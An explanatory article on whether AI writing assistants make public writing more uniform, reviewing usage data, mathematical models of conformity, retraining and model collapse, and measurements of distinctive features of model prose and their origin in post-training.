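# AI writing assistants and the homogenisation of public text

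## The argument and what would show it to be true

An AI writing assistant is a large language model that a company offers to the public as a chatbot or writing tool. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are similar. People use assistants to draft emails, reports, reviews and forum posts, and to polish text they have already written. Because a handful of models serve most of these writers, some researchers expect public writing to become more alike. On this view, a gardening forum, a law blog and a student newspaper that used to sound different will drift towards the prose of the model they share. This change is usually called homogenisation, which means that texts by different people or communities come to differ less from one another. A related term borrowed from farming, linguistic monoculture, means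 that a population's writing varies little in style because its members rely on the same model.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make a broad version of the argument in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that language models favour the most frequent patterns in their training text over rarer ones, and that the same few models now write for hundreds of millions of people. They expect people's perspectives and ways of reasoning to become more alike, as well as their wording. The paper is an opinion article that gathers other researchers' results, so it is more useful for understanding the argument than for testing it.

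A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, which gives it some command of many styles. In the next stage, called post-training, the model learns how to answer from human ratings and examples. Post-training turns a program that can continue almost any text into one that reliably gives helpful replies, and it is one suspected source of the style that readers recognise as AI prose.

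Style means how a writer says something: words, sentence structure, punctuation, tone and layout. Content means what the writer says: topics, claims, arguments and positions. Either can vary without the other: two people can take opposite sides on rent control in similar prose, or make the same case in very different prose. But an assistant asked to change only the style may change the content too. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

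### The chain of steps

Spelled out, the argument has six steps:

1. The assistant has a recognisable style.
2. Very many people use it.
3. They publish much of its output verbatim, that is, without changing it.
4. People who do not use the assistant pick up its style from what they read.
5. Communities come to write more alike.
6. Discussion becomes less diverse.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A model with an unmistakable style has little effect on public text if few people use it. A billion people could use it and still publish little of what it produces, because they ask it for recipes, rewrite its drafts, or send the result to one colleague. People can also have access to an assistant and not use it. Abdulhai and colleagues offered 55 people an assistant for writing a short argumentative essay, and 12 of them declined to generate any of the essay with it.

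Even if people publish the assistant's output verbatim and in bulk, readers may not imitate it. They may not notice the style, or they may notice it and avoid it for fear that others will think a machine wrote their text. The argument does not strictly require imitation, because communities converge if enough members of each one post the assistant's text. Imitation is a second way for writing to converge, and it matters most for people who write without the assistant. Its effect would also last longer, since people would keep the habit after they stopped using the assistant.

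The spread of a style also doesn't guarantee that communities will converge. If one community adopts the assistant and its neighbours ignore it, they may grow further apart. Communities that do end up sounding alike may still disagree as much as before, as newspaper columnists have long done under a shared house style. Opinions can also converge while prose stays varied. If everyone asks the same assistant what to think about a proposed law and then writes up the answer in their own words, positions narrow in a way that no measurement of style would detect.

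The moral case depends mostly on the last step. Sourati and colleagues appeal to John Stuart Mill, who thought that nobody could fully know a subject without hearing people of every opinion on it. Mill's point is about opinions, so it gives no direct reason to regret a loss of variety in punctuation. There are other reasons to care about style, since it expresses identity and readers often recognise an unusual point of view by its unusual voice. Sourati and colleagues also grant that some standardisation helps, because too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder, and a standard language can reduce bias against people who write in a nonstandard dialect. So even conclusive proof that communities write more alike would not show how much anyone has lost.

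The argument can also include a feedback loop, in which people absorb a model's habits and publish text that shows them, and developers train the next models on that text. If this happens on a large scale, the later steps partly produce the recognisable style that the argument starts from, and a small initial bias could grow from one generation of models to the next.

### How many people use assistants, and for what

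The steps in the argument that concern numbers of users are well supported. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, over 100 million of them paying. These users come from different populations that started with different ways of writing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

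People use ChatGPT for writing less than the argument might suggest. Chatterji and colleagues ran an automated classifier over a representative sample of conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing were the three most common topics and together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Writing dominated use for work. But United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of the same research, reports that writing's share of all use fell from 36% to 24%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a 24% share is still about 600 million messages about writing.

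About two thirds of the writing requests in that research, or some 400 million a day by the same arithmetic, were for ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text that the user supplied. Someone who brings a draft has already chosen the topic and the position, so editing will probably make style more uniform sooner than content, though assistants sometimes change content too. But a person who pastes in a rough paragraph and posts the assistant's version verbatim has still published the assistant's sentences, even if the idea was their own.

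Newer figures are consistent with this but don't include an updated percentage for writing. In August 2026 OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still listed writing among the leading uses, alongside practical guidance and information-seeking. It also reported that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, shows that writing is more common in work messages than in others. Both datasets exclude accounts managed by organisations, so they probably understate business writing.

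All of these figures count requests. A cover letter, an internal memo and a blog post fall under the same heading, though only the blog post is public. Estimating how much of the web AI has written requires evidence from published pages.

### Why one model differs from one influential author

Writers have always copied one another, and a popular novelist, a school curriculum or a style guide can spread a manner of writing across a whole country. Sourati and colleagues argue that AI assistants are more worrying because they supply finished reasoning and sentences. Schools, books and search engines leave the last part of the work to individuals, who have to absorb a way of reasoning and adapt it before using it, and in the process mix it with everything else they know. People who imitate a novelist do so imperfectly, and the imperfections keep them different from one another, but text pasted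 from an assistant has no such imperfections.

A model's choices also differ in how they are distributed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its assistant Claude, sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. It says that because so many people with different needs send Claude messages, Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response given everyone who might plausibly be asking. Its example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, where most askers are curious or cautious and a few may mean harm.

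The same reasoning applies to prose. A columnist who starts ending every paragraph with a short maxim changes one column, but a model with the same habit produces maxims wherever its policy favours them, on the same day and in communities that have never read one another. Askell and colleagues note that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can be "duplicated across conversations" and become harder to correct. They are discussing errors of judgement when Claude acts on its own initiative, but a verbal tic repeats in the same way.

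Askell and colleagues also write that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. They want it to favour approaches that support good collective reasoning over excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". That passage concerns views rather than prose. An assistant could satisfy it by giving a fair account of every side of every political dispute, and still give everybody that account in the same cadence and layout. On polishing, they say that someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want substantive changes to its content. An assistant that followed this guidance perfectly would leave each writer's claims intact, but might still rewrite every essay in the same voice.

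A single policy need not produce uniform output, though, because it can call for different responses in different circumstances. Askell and colleagues let users switch on crude language or harsh, undiplomatic feedback, and they let businesses that build products on Claude give it a different name and personality. A model that matched the register of each draft it received would also be following one policy, and it would preserve most of the variety in those drafts. The comparison with policies does show that a model's habits appear across all its users together, whereas human authors' quirks tend to be independent and partly cancel out. We can learn only by testing how strong a model's habits are and how far a prompt can shift them.

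### Five communities and one construction

"More alike" can mean several things, and a small calculation shows how much those meanings can differ. Suppose five communities of equal size use a turn of phrase 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 times per 1,000 words and, for simplicity, that every text uses it at exactly its community's rate. The assistant uses it 12 times per 1,000 words. Now suppose the assistant's texts replace half of those in each community. Each community's average moves halfway to 12, so the five averages become 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11.

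Between-community variation is how far the typical text of one community differs from that of another. The variance of the community averages, which is their average squared distance from the mean, measures it. Before the assistant arrived, the averages had a mean of 6 and a variance of 8. Afterwards they have a mean of 9 and a variance of 2, so between-community variation has fallen by three quarters.

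Within-community variation, how far texts inside one community differ from one another, has moved in the opposite direction. It started at zero. Now each community contains two kinds of text: its own, and the assistant's at 12. In the community that began at 2, every text sits 5 away from the new average of 7, which gives a variance of 25. The other four communities have variances of 16, 9, 4 and 1, and the average over all five is 11. With communities of equal size, the variance over all texts is the sum of the two parts, so it has risen from 8 to 13. The same calculation for other levels of adoption gives:

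| Share of texts from the assistant | Community averages | Variance between communities | Variance within communities | Variance over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 25% | 4.5, 6, 7.5, 9, 10.5 | 4.5 | 8.25 | 12.75 |
| 50% | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 75% | 9.5, 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5 | 0.5 | 8.25 | 8.75 |
| 100% | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between communities shrinks at every step. Overall variety rises at first and falls below its starting point only when the assistant supplies about 78% of all texts. Both are zero at full adoption. At the halfway mark, someone who pooled all the texts would correctly report that writing had become more varied, while someone who compared community averages would correctly report that it had become more uniform.

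These results depend partly on the assistant's rate being outside the range of the communities' rates. If it used the phrase 6 times per 1,000 words, in the middle of the range, half adoption would again cut the variance between communities to 2, but the variance over all texts would also fall, from 8 to 4. The results also depend on equal adoption. If only the community at 10 used the assistant for half its texts, its average would rise to 11, the other four would not change, and the variance between communities would grow from 8 to nearly 10. Even when adoption is equal, some communities change more than others. In the original example, the community at 2 moves by 5 and the community at 10 moves by only 1. Sourati and colleagues argue that real assistants lean towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and highly educated people. If so, the writers who start furthest from those norms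 stand to lose the most of their own style.

A simple word count captures very little of this. In the original example, average use of the phrase rises from 6 to 9 per 1,000 words. The average would rise by the same amount if every community added 3 uses to its old rate and ended at 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, but the differences between communities would be unchanged. A word becoming more common, communities moving closer together and overall variety falling are therefore three separate findings, and each needs its own evidence. All three concern only wording, since the five communities could all reach 12 uses per 1,000 words and still disagree about every subject they discuss.

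## Mathematical models of writers who share one assistant

Researchers can use a mathematical model to calculate how far writing would converge if people and assistants behaved in a specified way. The model can't show that anyone behaves that way, but it can show which steps of the argument need extra assumptions. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled writers who use an assistant repeatedly and gradually adopt some of its habits. Their model covers style, not content.

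### Style as a set of proportions

The model starts from a list of linguistic features, such as words, sentence constructions and linking phrases. A writer's style is a probability distribution over the list, a set of proportions that add up to 1. Suppose the list contains only two ways to set off an aside, dashes and brackets. Ana uses dashes for 20% of her asides and brackets for the rest. Ben uses dashes for 80%, and the assistant for 90%. Thejaswi and colleagues prefer a distribution to a fixed description because nobody writes the same way for every task and audience, and an assistant's style also changes with the prompt.

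In each round, writers see the assistant's suggestions and move part of the way towards a target:

new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × target

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

The conformity weight, λ, runs from 0 to 1. A writer with λ = 0 keeps their own preferred style, and a writer with λ = 1 ends up writing exactly like the assistant. The other weight, α, sets how quickly a writer's style moves toward its target. If α is 0.2 and the target stays fixed, about 11% of the initial distance remains after ten rounds. With a fixed assistant, α affects only how quickly writers approach their final styles, which depend on λ.

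The weight λ combines two steps of the argument, publishing the assistant's text verbatim and imitating it. A writer who pastes the assistant's text into half of their posts could have the same λ as one who has absorbed half of its habits.

### A fixed, a retrained and a personalised assistant

If Ana and Ben both have a conformity weight λ of 0.5 and the assistant never changes, Ana ends at 55%, halfway between her preferred 20% and the assistant's 90%, and Ben ends at 85%. The gap between them halves, from 60 percentage points to 30. In general, the difference between any two writers shrinks to (1 − λ) times the difference between their preferred styles. Squared differences shrink to (1 − λ)² times their original size, here a quarter, which is why half adoption cut the variance between the five communities by three quarters in the earlier calculation.

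Suppose the company now retrains the assistant repeatedly on its users' text. After each round, the assistant's new style is a mixture of its old style and the average of what its users currently write. Its style gradually moves from the original 90% to 50%, the average of Ana's and Ben's preferences. Ana ends at 35% and Ben at 65%, so the gap is again 30 points. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that whenever all writers have the same λ, retraining moves the common norm but leaves the spread between writers unchanged.

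That result counts against the simplest version of the feedback loop, in which a small bias in one generation of models grows in the next. In this model, the company's initial bias disappears because writers always keep their preferred styles and keep feeding them back into the training data.

In the third case each writer has a personalised assistant. The assistants start out identical, but each then learns from a mixture of its own user's text and everybody's, where ρ is the share that comes from its own user. At ρ = 0 every assistant learns the same thing, and the result is the same as with one retrained assistant. At ρ = 0.5, Ana's assistant settles at 40% dashes and Ben's at 60%. Ana ends at 30% and Ben at 70%, a gap of 40 points between the two writers.

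| Case (λ = 0.5) | Ana's dashes | Ben's dashes | Gap | Quadratic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred styles | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 0.36 |
| Fixed shared assistant | 55% | 85% | 30 points | 0.09 |
| Retrained shared assistant | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 0.09 |
| Personalised assistants (ρ = 0.5) | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 0.16 |

Quadratic diversity is half the average squared distance between pairs of writers, and for Ana and Ben it equals the squared gap. When everyone has the same λ, personalisation multiplies diversity by 1/(1 − ρλ)² relative to a shared assistant. In the example the multiplier is 1/0.75², or about 1.78, so diversity rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Ana and Ben are still more alike than if they had written alone, and they return fully to their own styles only when ρ reaches 1.

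Personalisation works in this model because a writer gives up little by conforming to an assistant that already resembles them. ρ therefore has to describe style. If an assistant remembers and mentions a user's job and dietary requirements but writes in the same style for everyone, its ρ is zero.

The result about retraining depends on the writers conforming equally. Suppose Ana ignores the assistant while Ben keeps his weight of 0.5. With the fixed assistant, Ana stays at 20% and Ben goes to 85%, so the gap between them widens. With the retrained assistant, the norm settles at 40%, nearer to Ana's preference than to Ben's, because writers who conform less put more of their own style into the training data. Ben ends at 60%, and the gap narrows to 40 points.

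Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers with ten features and randomly drawn conformity weights. Rescaled quadratic diversity ended at about 0.083 with a fixed assistant, 0.067 with a retrained one and 0.107 with personalised ones. The researchers warn that the order of the first two results depends on the chosen settings. Real users surely differ in how much they conform, so retraining would probably change diversity, but the theory doesn't determine whether it would rise or fall.

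### Why retraining can still narrow writing

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) reports a much more pessimistic result from retraining. In its model, nobody wants to sound like the assistant or gains anything from doing so, and people are only saving effort.

Each user has a preferred output, which the model represents as a single number. For an abstract this could be its length, and for a news article how far it leans to the left or right. The assistant has information about how preferences vary across the population, but not about what this user wants. The user can convey that through longer prompts, corrections and edits, though conveying it more precisely takes more effort. The assistant then returns a weighted average of what the user conveyed and the population's average preference. Users can instead do the whole task themselves, which takes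 a fixed amount of effort.

People with common tastes accept the default because it is close enough. People with less common tastes put some work into steering the assistant, and those with the most unusual tastes may find it quicker to write without it. The users who end up with output furthest from what they wanted are those whose tastes are almost, but not quite, unusual enough to make correcting the default worthwhile. When everyone uses the assistant, outputs always vary less than preferences do. This is true even though the assistant's model of the population is perfectly accurate, so homogenisation here doesn't require a biased model.

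Retraining then makes homogenisation worse, because the next assistant learns from outputs already clustered around the average. It therefore expects users to want something average and gives less weight to what they tell it. If preferences have a variance of 1 and a user's message has a noise variance of 1, the assistant gives the message a weight of one half. If the variance it expects falls to a quarter, and the expected distribution stays normal, the weight falls to one fifth. Users then have to work harder for the same result, and some stop trying.

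Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the assistant and there is a limit to how unusual preferences can be, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. Without such a limit, outputs can't all become identical in finite time as long as the variance of preferences is finite, although their variety may still shrink towards zero. The researchers believe variety does shrink towards zero when preferences follow a bell curve, but they have not proved it.

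The two models give different results for retraining because they treat λ differently. Thejaswi and colleagues hold it fixed, so writers keep asserting their own style with the same strength whatever the assistant does. Castro and colleagues in effect let it rise as the assistant gets harder to steer. Which assumption is more realistic depends on users' patience, which would have to be measured and could differ between a novelist and someone answering a customer complaint.

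If writing without the assistant takes a finite amount of effort, the spiral never reduces the variance of outputs below some positive floor. In simulations, the variance moves in cycles. The assistant becomes so generic that the most unusual users stop using it, their own writing then enters the training data, the assistant improves, and they come back. The choice of training data also affects the variance. Adding human text from the most unusual 1% of people in each round kept the variance at 0.57, compared with 1 in the original population. Adding text from the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05, because their writing mostly duplicated what the assistant already produced.

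Better personalisation also helps in this model, by making it easier for users to tell the assistant what they want, but only if it comes early enough. Once the assistant has learned that everybody wants the same thing, what a user tells it no longer affects its output, so later improvements to the interface don't help.

Both models also leave out sampling error. Companies train on a finite sample of text, and rare forms can be missing from it by chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. In ten rolls, a fair die has about a one in six chance of never landing on 2. If that happens and you reweight the die to match those rolls, it can never land on 2 again. A rare construction can vanish from a model in the same way, and researchers call the accumulated damage model collapse. Thejaswi and colleagues average whole distributions exactly, so their version of retraining can't produce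 it.

The risk of model collapse depends on how developers retrain their models. According to the survey of earlier work in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), adding new machine-made text to the old data helps protect against collapse. The survey also cites a catalogue of eight definitions of collapse, so two papers that report it may have found different things. The loss of diversity may also be uneven. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports that surface markers become more frequent under self-training while deep syntax dies out. A single diversity score could miss this pattern.

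Sharing an assistant may also reduce quality. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, assume that an assistant's work gets worse as more people use it, and model pairs of people who share the benefits of a joint task. In one example, human work is worth 4.5 and takes 2 units of effort, using the assistant takes 1.5, and the value of the assistant's work would fall by 2 if everyone used it. Half the population ends up using it, and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Each user saves effort, but the decline in quality affects everyone who uses the assistant or works with someone who does. The model shows a gain for tasks that people wouldn't otherwise do, such as routine transcription. Because the decline in quality is an assumption of the model, the result isn't evidence that collapse is happening.

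### How far writers would choose to conform

So far λ has been a given. Thejaswi and colleagues next let writers choose it, with a fixed assistant, and ask whether the choices that suit each writer also suit the group. A writer's payoff has three parts:

- **Legibility:** a reward for writing close to the assistant's norm, because readers, reviewers or employers find it clear and polished. Its strength is b.
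- **Authenticity:** a cost of departing from one's own preferred style. Its strength is c.
- **Distinctiveness:** a benefit from differing from other writers. Its strength is θ.

All three depend on squared distances between styles. The distance between two writers appears in both of their payoffs, so a writer who moves towards the assistant counts their own loss of distinctiveness but has no reason to count the loss to everyone they used to contrast with. In a large population the effect on any one other writer is tiny, but more writers are affected, so the total does not vanish. Even a writer who never uses the assistant loses when others conform, because there are fewer distinctive styles to contrast with.

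Take a population in which everyone has b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, and whose preferred styles all lie equally far from the assistant's. Write k for 1 − λ, the share of their difference from the assistant that writers keep. Apart from a term that depends only on other people's choices, and in units of half the squared distance between a preferred style and the assistant's, each writer wants to maximise:

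(θ − b)k² − c(1 − k)² = −2k² − (1 − k)²

The best value is k = 1/3, so writers choose a conformity of 2/3. A planner acting for the whole group would count θ twice, once for the writer and once for the others who value the contrast. The expression then becomes −k² − (1 − k)², so the best k is 1/2 and the best conformity is also 1/2. Quadratic diversity is proportional to k², which is 1/4 at the planner's choice and 1/9 at the writers' own. Thejaswi and colleagues call the ratio of the planner's diversity to the writers' the price of monoculture, which is 2.25 here.

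This ratio compares levels of diversity, and writers' welfare changes much less. In the same units, each writer's payoff would be −1 if nobody conformed, −0.5 at the level of conformity the planner would choose, and about −0.56 at the level writers choose for themselves. Writers end up less varied than they would like, but they still get eight ninths of the benefit the assistant could have brought them.

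Changing b and θ, with c kept at 1, gives quite different verdicts:

| b | θ | Conformity writers choose | Best for the group | Diversity left | Price of monoculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 6% | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 11% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 25% | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

In the first row, nobody cares about being distinctive. Writers lose about 94% of their original diversity, which is exactly what the group would have chosen, so this is harmless standardisation, like agreeing on a spelling. In the third row, writers keep four times as much diversity, but all of their conformity is wasteful from the group's point of view. Across populations, the price can grow without limit when θ is large compared with c.

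These payoffs cover only writers. Thejaswi and colleagues note that readers may also value variety, which would make the true loss larger than the loss calculated in the game. This matters for public discussion, where readers far outnumber writers. But readers also benefit from clear prose, and the proposed extension adds only their taste for variety. Counting both could raise or lower the best level of conformity.

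### Shared advice in hiring and in word games

The idea that sensible individual choices can add up to too much sameness appeared earlier in research on hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

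If both firms use the algorithm, they share one ranking of candidates, and the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. An independent evaluator would give the second firm a chance to find a candidate the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, but both would do better if neither had it.

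The losses in their examples are small: about 4% in one case, and in another, with three firms, a payoff of 0.551 for each firm instead of 0.552. In one standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. They left open how large the loss could be in general. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Robert Kleinberg (not Jon), Sinanaj and Tardos proved that firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total welfare. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. This bound on welfare is consistent with the unlimited price of monoculture, which measures diversity.

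Hiring is an imperfect guide to writing. Independence has a benefit in the hiring model because two firms can't employ the same person and a shared algorithm can get the correct ranking of candidates wrong. Two people can end a post with the same maxim without taking anything from each other, unless someone values the difference. Thejaswi and colleagues' model of writing includes a benefit from independence because they assume one, through θ.

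Some writers compete to be different, and *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) studies what happens when they share a tool. In an example with two producers, one kind of content is worth 3 and another is worth 2, and producers who pick the same kind split its value. A lone producer would always pick the first kind, but when two compete, each picks it 80% of the time. The total value produced would be highest if each picked it 60% of the time, averaging 3.8 instead of 3.6. Variety increases with more competitors or a harsher penalty for duplication, but it never exceeds the level that would be best for everyone and is usually lower.

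This is the most encouraging of the theoretical results, but it applies only where writers benefit from novelty. A columnist or novelist has a reason to avoid the assistant's default, while someone writing to a landlord or reviewing a product has almost none. Raghavan also assumes that rewording prompts can change a tool's output only so much, which makes switching tools a more reliable way to be different. How much switching helps depends on how similar different companies' models are.

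### The assumptions, and what researchers would have to measure

The assumption most likely to fail is that conformity is fixed. Han (2026) argues in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that people may adopt a form at first and then drop it once it becomes known as typical of AI. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, the weight λ can't go below zero, so writers can ignore the assistant but can't react against it. Modelling a backlash would require a negative weight, at least for features that readers have learned to spot.

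Preferred styles are also fixed in the model, which is why diversity survives retraining. If years of reading the assistant's prose changed what people like, and not only what they write, their preferences might no longer preserve that diversity. Children who learn to write with an assistant may never form a separate preference.

The game also assumes orthogonal styles, which means that no two writers differ from the assistant in related directions. This is mathematically possible only if there are more features than writers, a condition that is hard to meet for a service with a billion users. The assumption also fits communities poorly. Members of a gardening forum, for example, probably differ from the assistant in similar ways, such as being chattier. Thejaswi and colleagues show that when styles overlap like this, the harm to others can become a benefit. For example, Ana and Ben both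 use fewer dashes than the assistant. If Ben alone moves from 80% to 85%, he moves away from Ana, and both become more distinctive.

The model also leaves out other influences on language, such as friends, editors, teachers and television. These could slow convergence, or speed it up if they had adopted the assistant's style. None of the model's numbers come from data. The simulations draw styles and conformity weights at random, so they can illustrate how the mechanisms differ but can't forecast how similar anyone's writing will become.

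To set the parameters from data, researchers would need samples of people's writing from before they used an assistant, to estimate their preferred styles, and samples of what the assistant produces for the prompts people actually give it. They would then have to follow the same people until their style settles, and compare them with similar people who don't use the assistant, since writing changes for other reasons too. An update that abruptly changed the assistant's habits would be especially useful, because if users' habits followed some time later, that would be good evidence for a positive λ. Han predicts that this should sometimes happen. Mostly, only the companies know the details of retraining, including whose text they add and how much of the old data they keep.

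Measuring the effect of personalisation requires an experiment that randomly assigns people different versions of an assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 992 people over five days. Some used an ordinary model, some a model that remembered earlier conversations, and some a model that had their answers to a survey. The participants were asking for advice, so the results don't show how personalisation affects prose style, but a longer experiment with the same design and writing tasks could estimate how much variety personalisation preserves.

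The value of distinctiveness, θ, would be the hardest to estimate, because writers' choices depend only on b − θ and c, so how much they conform doesn't reveal θ itself. A population with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1 chooses a conformity of 2/3, as does one with b = 2, c = 1 and θ = 0. Their writing would converge to the same degree, but the first has a price of monoculture of 2.25, while the second loses nothing. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary how distinctive other people's writing is while keeping a participant's own text the same, and measure what the participant would give up for others' writing to be more distinctive.

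## Tests of model output: how uniform it is and where its style comes from

Thejaswi and colleagues assumed that their imaginary assistant had a style. Researchers test whether real assistants have one by giving a model and a person the same writing task and comparing the results.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues compared the output of six models with human writing. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they gave the models 500 words of human writing, asked for the next 500, and measured 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. The post-trained models used present participial clauses, as in "she opened the door, revealing a garden", two to five times as often as people. They used nominalisations, nouns made from other words (such as "implementation" from "implement"), one and a half to two times as often.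 OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. A classifier that had to pick a passage's source from seven possible sources, a person or one of the six models, was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

Those models are now old, and the words they overuse have probably changed, but the grammar may be more durable. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) notes that Reinhart and colleagues found that the gap persisted in larger models and was wider in post-trained models than in base models, which have had only the first stage of training.

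Later work describes a similar noun-heavy, impersonal style. Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays written with a model had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. Much of the drop in pronouns was in "I", and the essays also had less of the personal experience that tends to follow it. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that model prose has a smaller vocabulary and less varied phrasing than human text. It counts 2,787 uses of "one of the most" in a large collection of model prose, compared with 870 in the matching human collection.

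The difference is much smaller when a model only revises human text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used linguistic features to distinguish scientific prose modified by language models from human prose. The modified texts had more negations and adverbial clauses, and fewer conjunctions and dates. But given one text of each kind, the statistical model would identify the modified one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Human writing also varies a lot, so the raw gap between model and human text is hard to interpret. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore divides that gap by the usual difference between two consecutive passages of human text.

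### A figure of speech that depends on genre

Readers often name one construction as the mark of AI prose: "This is not a recipe. It is a way of life." Its name in classical rhetoric is epanorthosis, a correction that replaces a statement with a stronger one. Boggia counted it in texts generated by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude and in human texts of the same genres. The prompts did not mention it.

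| Genre | Human texts, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

On these counts, Claude uses the figure more than human writers do in speeches and less in informal answers, and a single average would hide both differences. Only those two differences were statistically significant, and Boggia says neither would remain so after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once. Many of the human speeches, essays and works of fiction are at least a century old, so some of the difference may come from the period.

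The counting method raises another doubt. When Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were correct, but only 17% of those in human text were. Most of the false hits were ordinary uses of "but". If the English version has the same error rates, the human rate in informal answers falls from 8.2 to about 1.4 and Claude's from 1.3 to about 1.1, so the underuse almost disappears. The excess in speeches becomes far larger, and a large excess appears in argumentative essays. The correction is rough, since error rates surely differ between genres and languages, but it makes the overuse more believable than the underuse.

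### Why post-training is the main suspect

Researchers can see what post-training adds by comparing a base model with the finished version of the same model. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model write the second halves. The base version used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. Of the 32 words that other researchers had already listed as overused by models, 28 were more frequent in the post-trained version. Both versions had learned from the same initial text, so that text alone can't explain the difference.

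Juzek and Ward suspected that models learn to favour certain words from human ratings, which companies often collect by paying people to say which of two answers is better. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa and some in Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in these regions. Each participant compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many of the favoured words. After the researchers excluded careless participants, about 4,000 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the abstract with more of these words.

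The preference was small and not uniform. In pairs where one abstract contained "nuanced", only 46.6% preferred the version with more suspect words, perhaps because "nuanced" stood out. The experiment shows that raters can have a bias that could explain Llama's habits, but not that the bias caused them. The two versions of Llama differ in other ways too, and the abstracts may have differed in sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

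A slight preference can have a large effect because training amplifies it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, work this out for a related bias, a liking for typical text. Among answers that are equally good, their model of training gives:

new probability ∝ (base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly the raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its base version. If α is zero, γ is 1 and nothing changes. Suppose a base model asked for a coffee joke tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally funny one 40% of the time. If γ is 5, the finished model tells the first joke 88% of the time. With hundreds of possible jokes, nearly all of the probability can end up on one.

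*Verbalized Sampling* tested raters for this bias using 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality.

A liking for typical text would make common answers more common, and so reduce variety, but it would not normally multiply the frequency of a word like "nuanced", which the base model hardly ever used. For that to happen, raters or someone else who shapes the training data must favour particular words, possibly because those words sound careful or learned to a person skimming an unfamiliar abstract. Juzek and Ward suggest something like this but did not test it.

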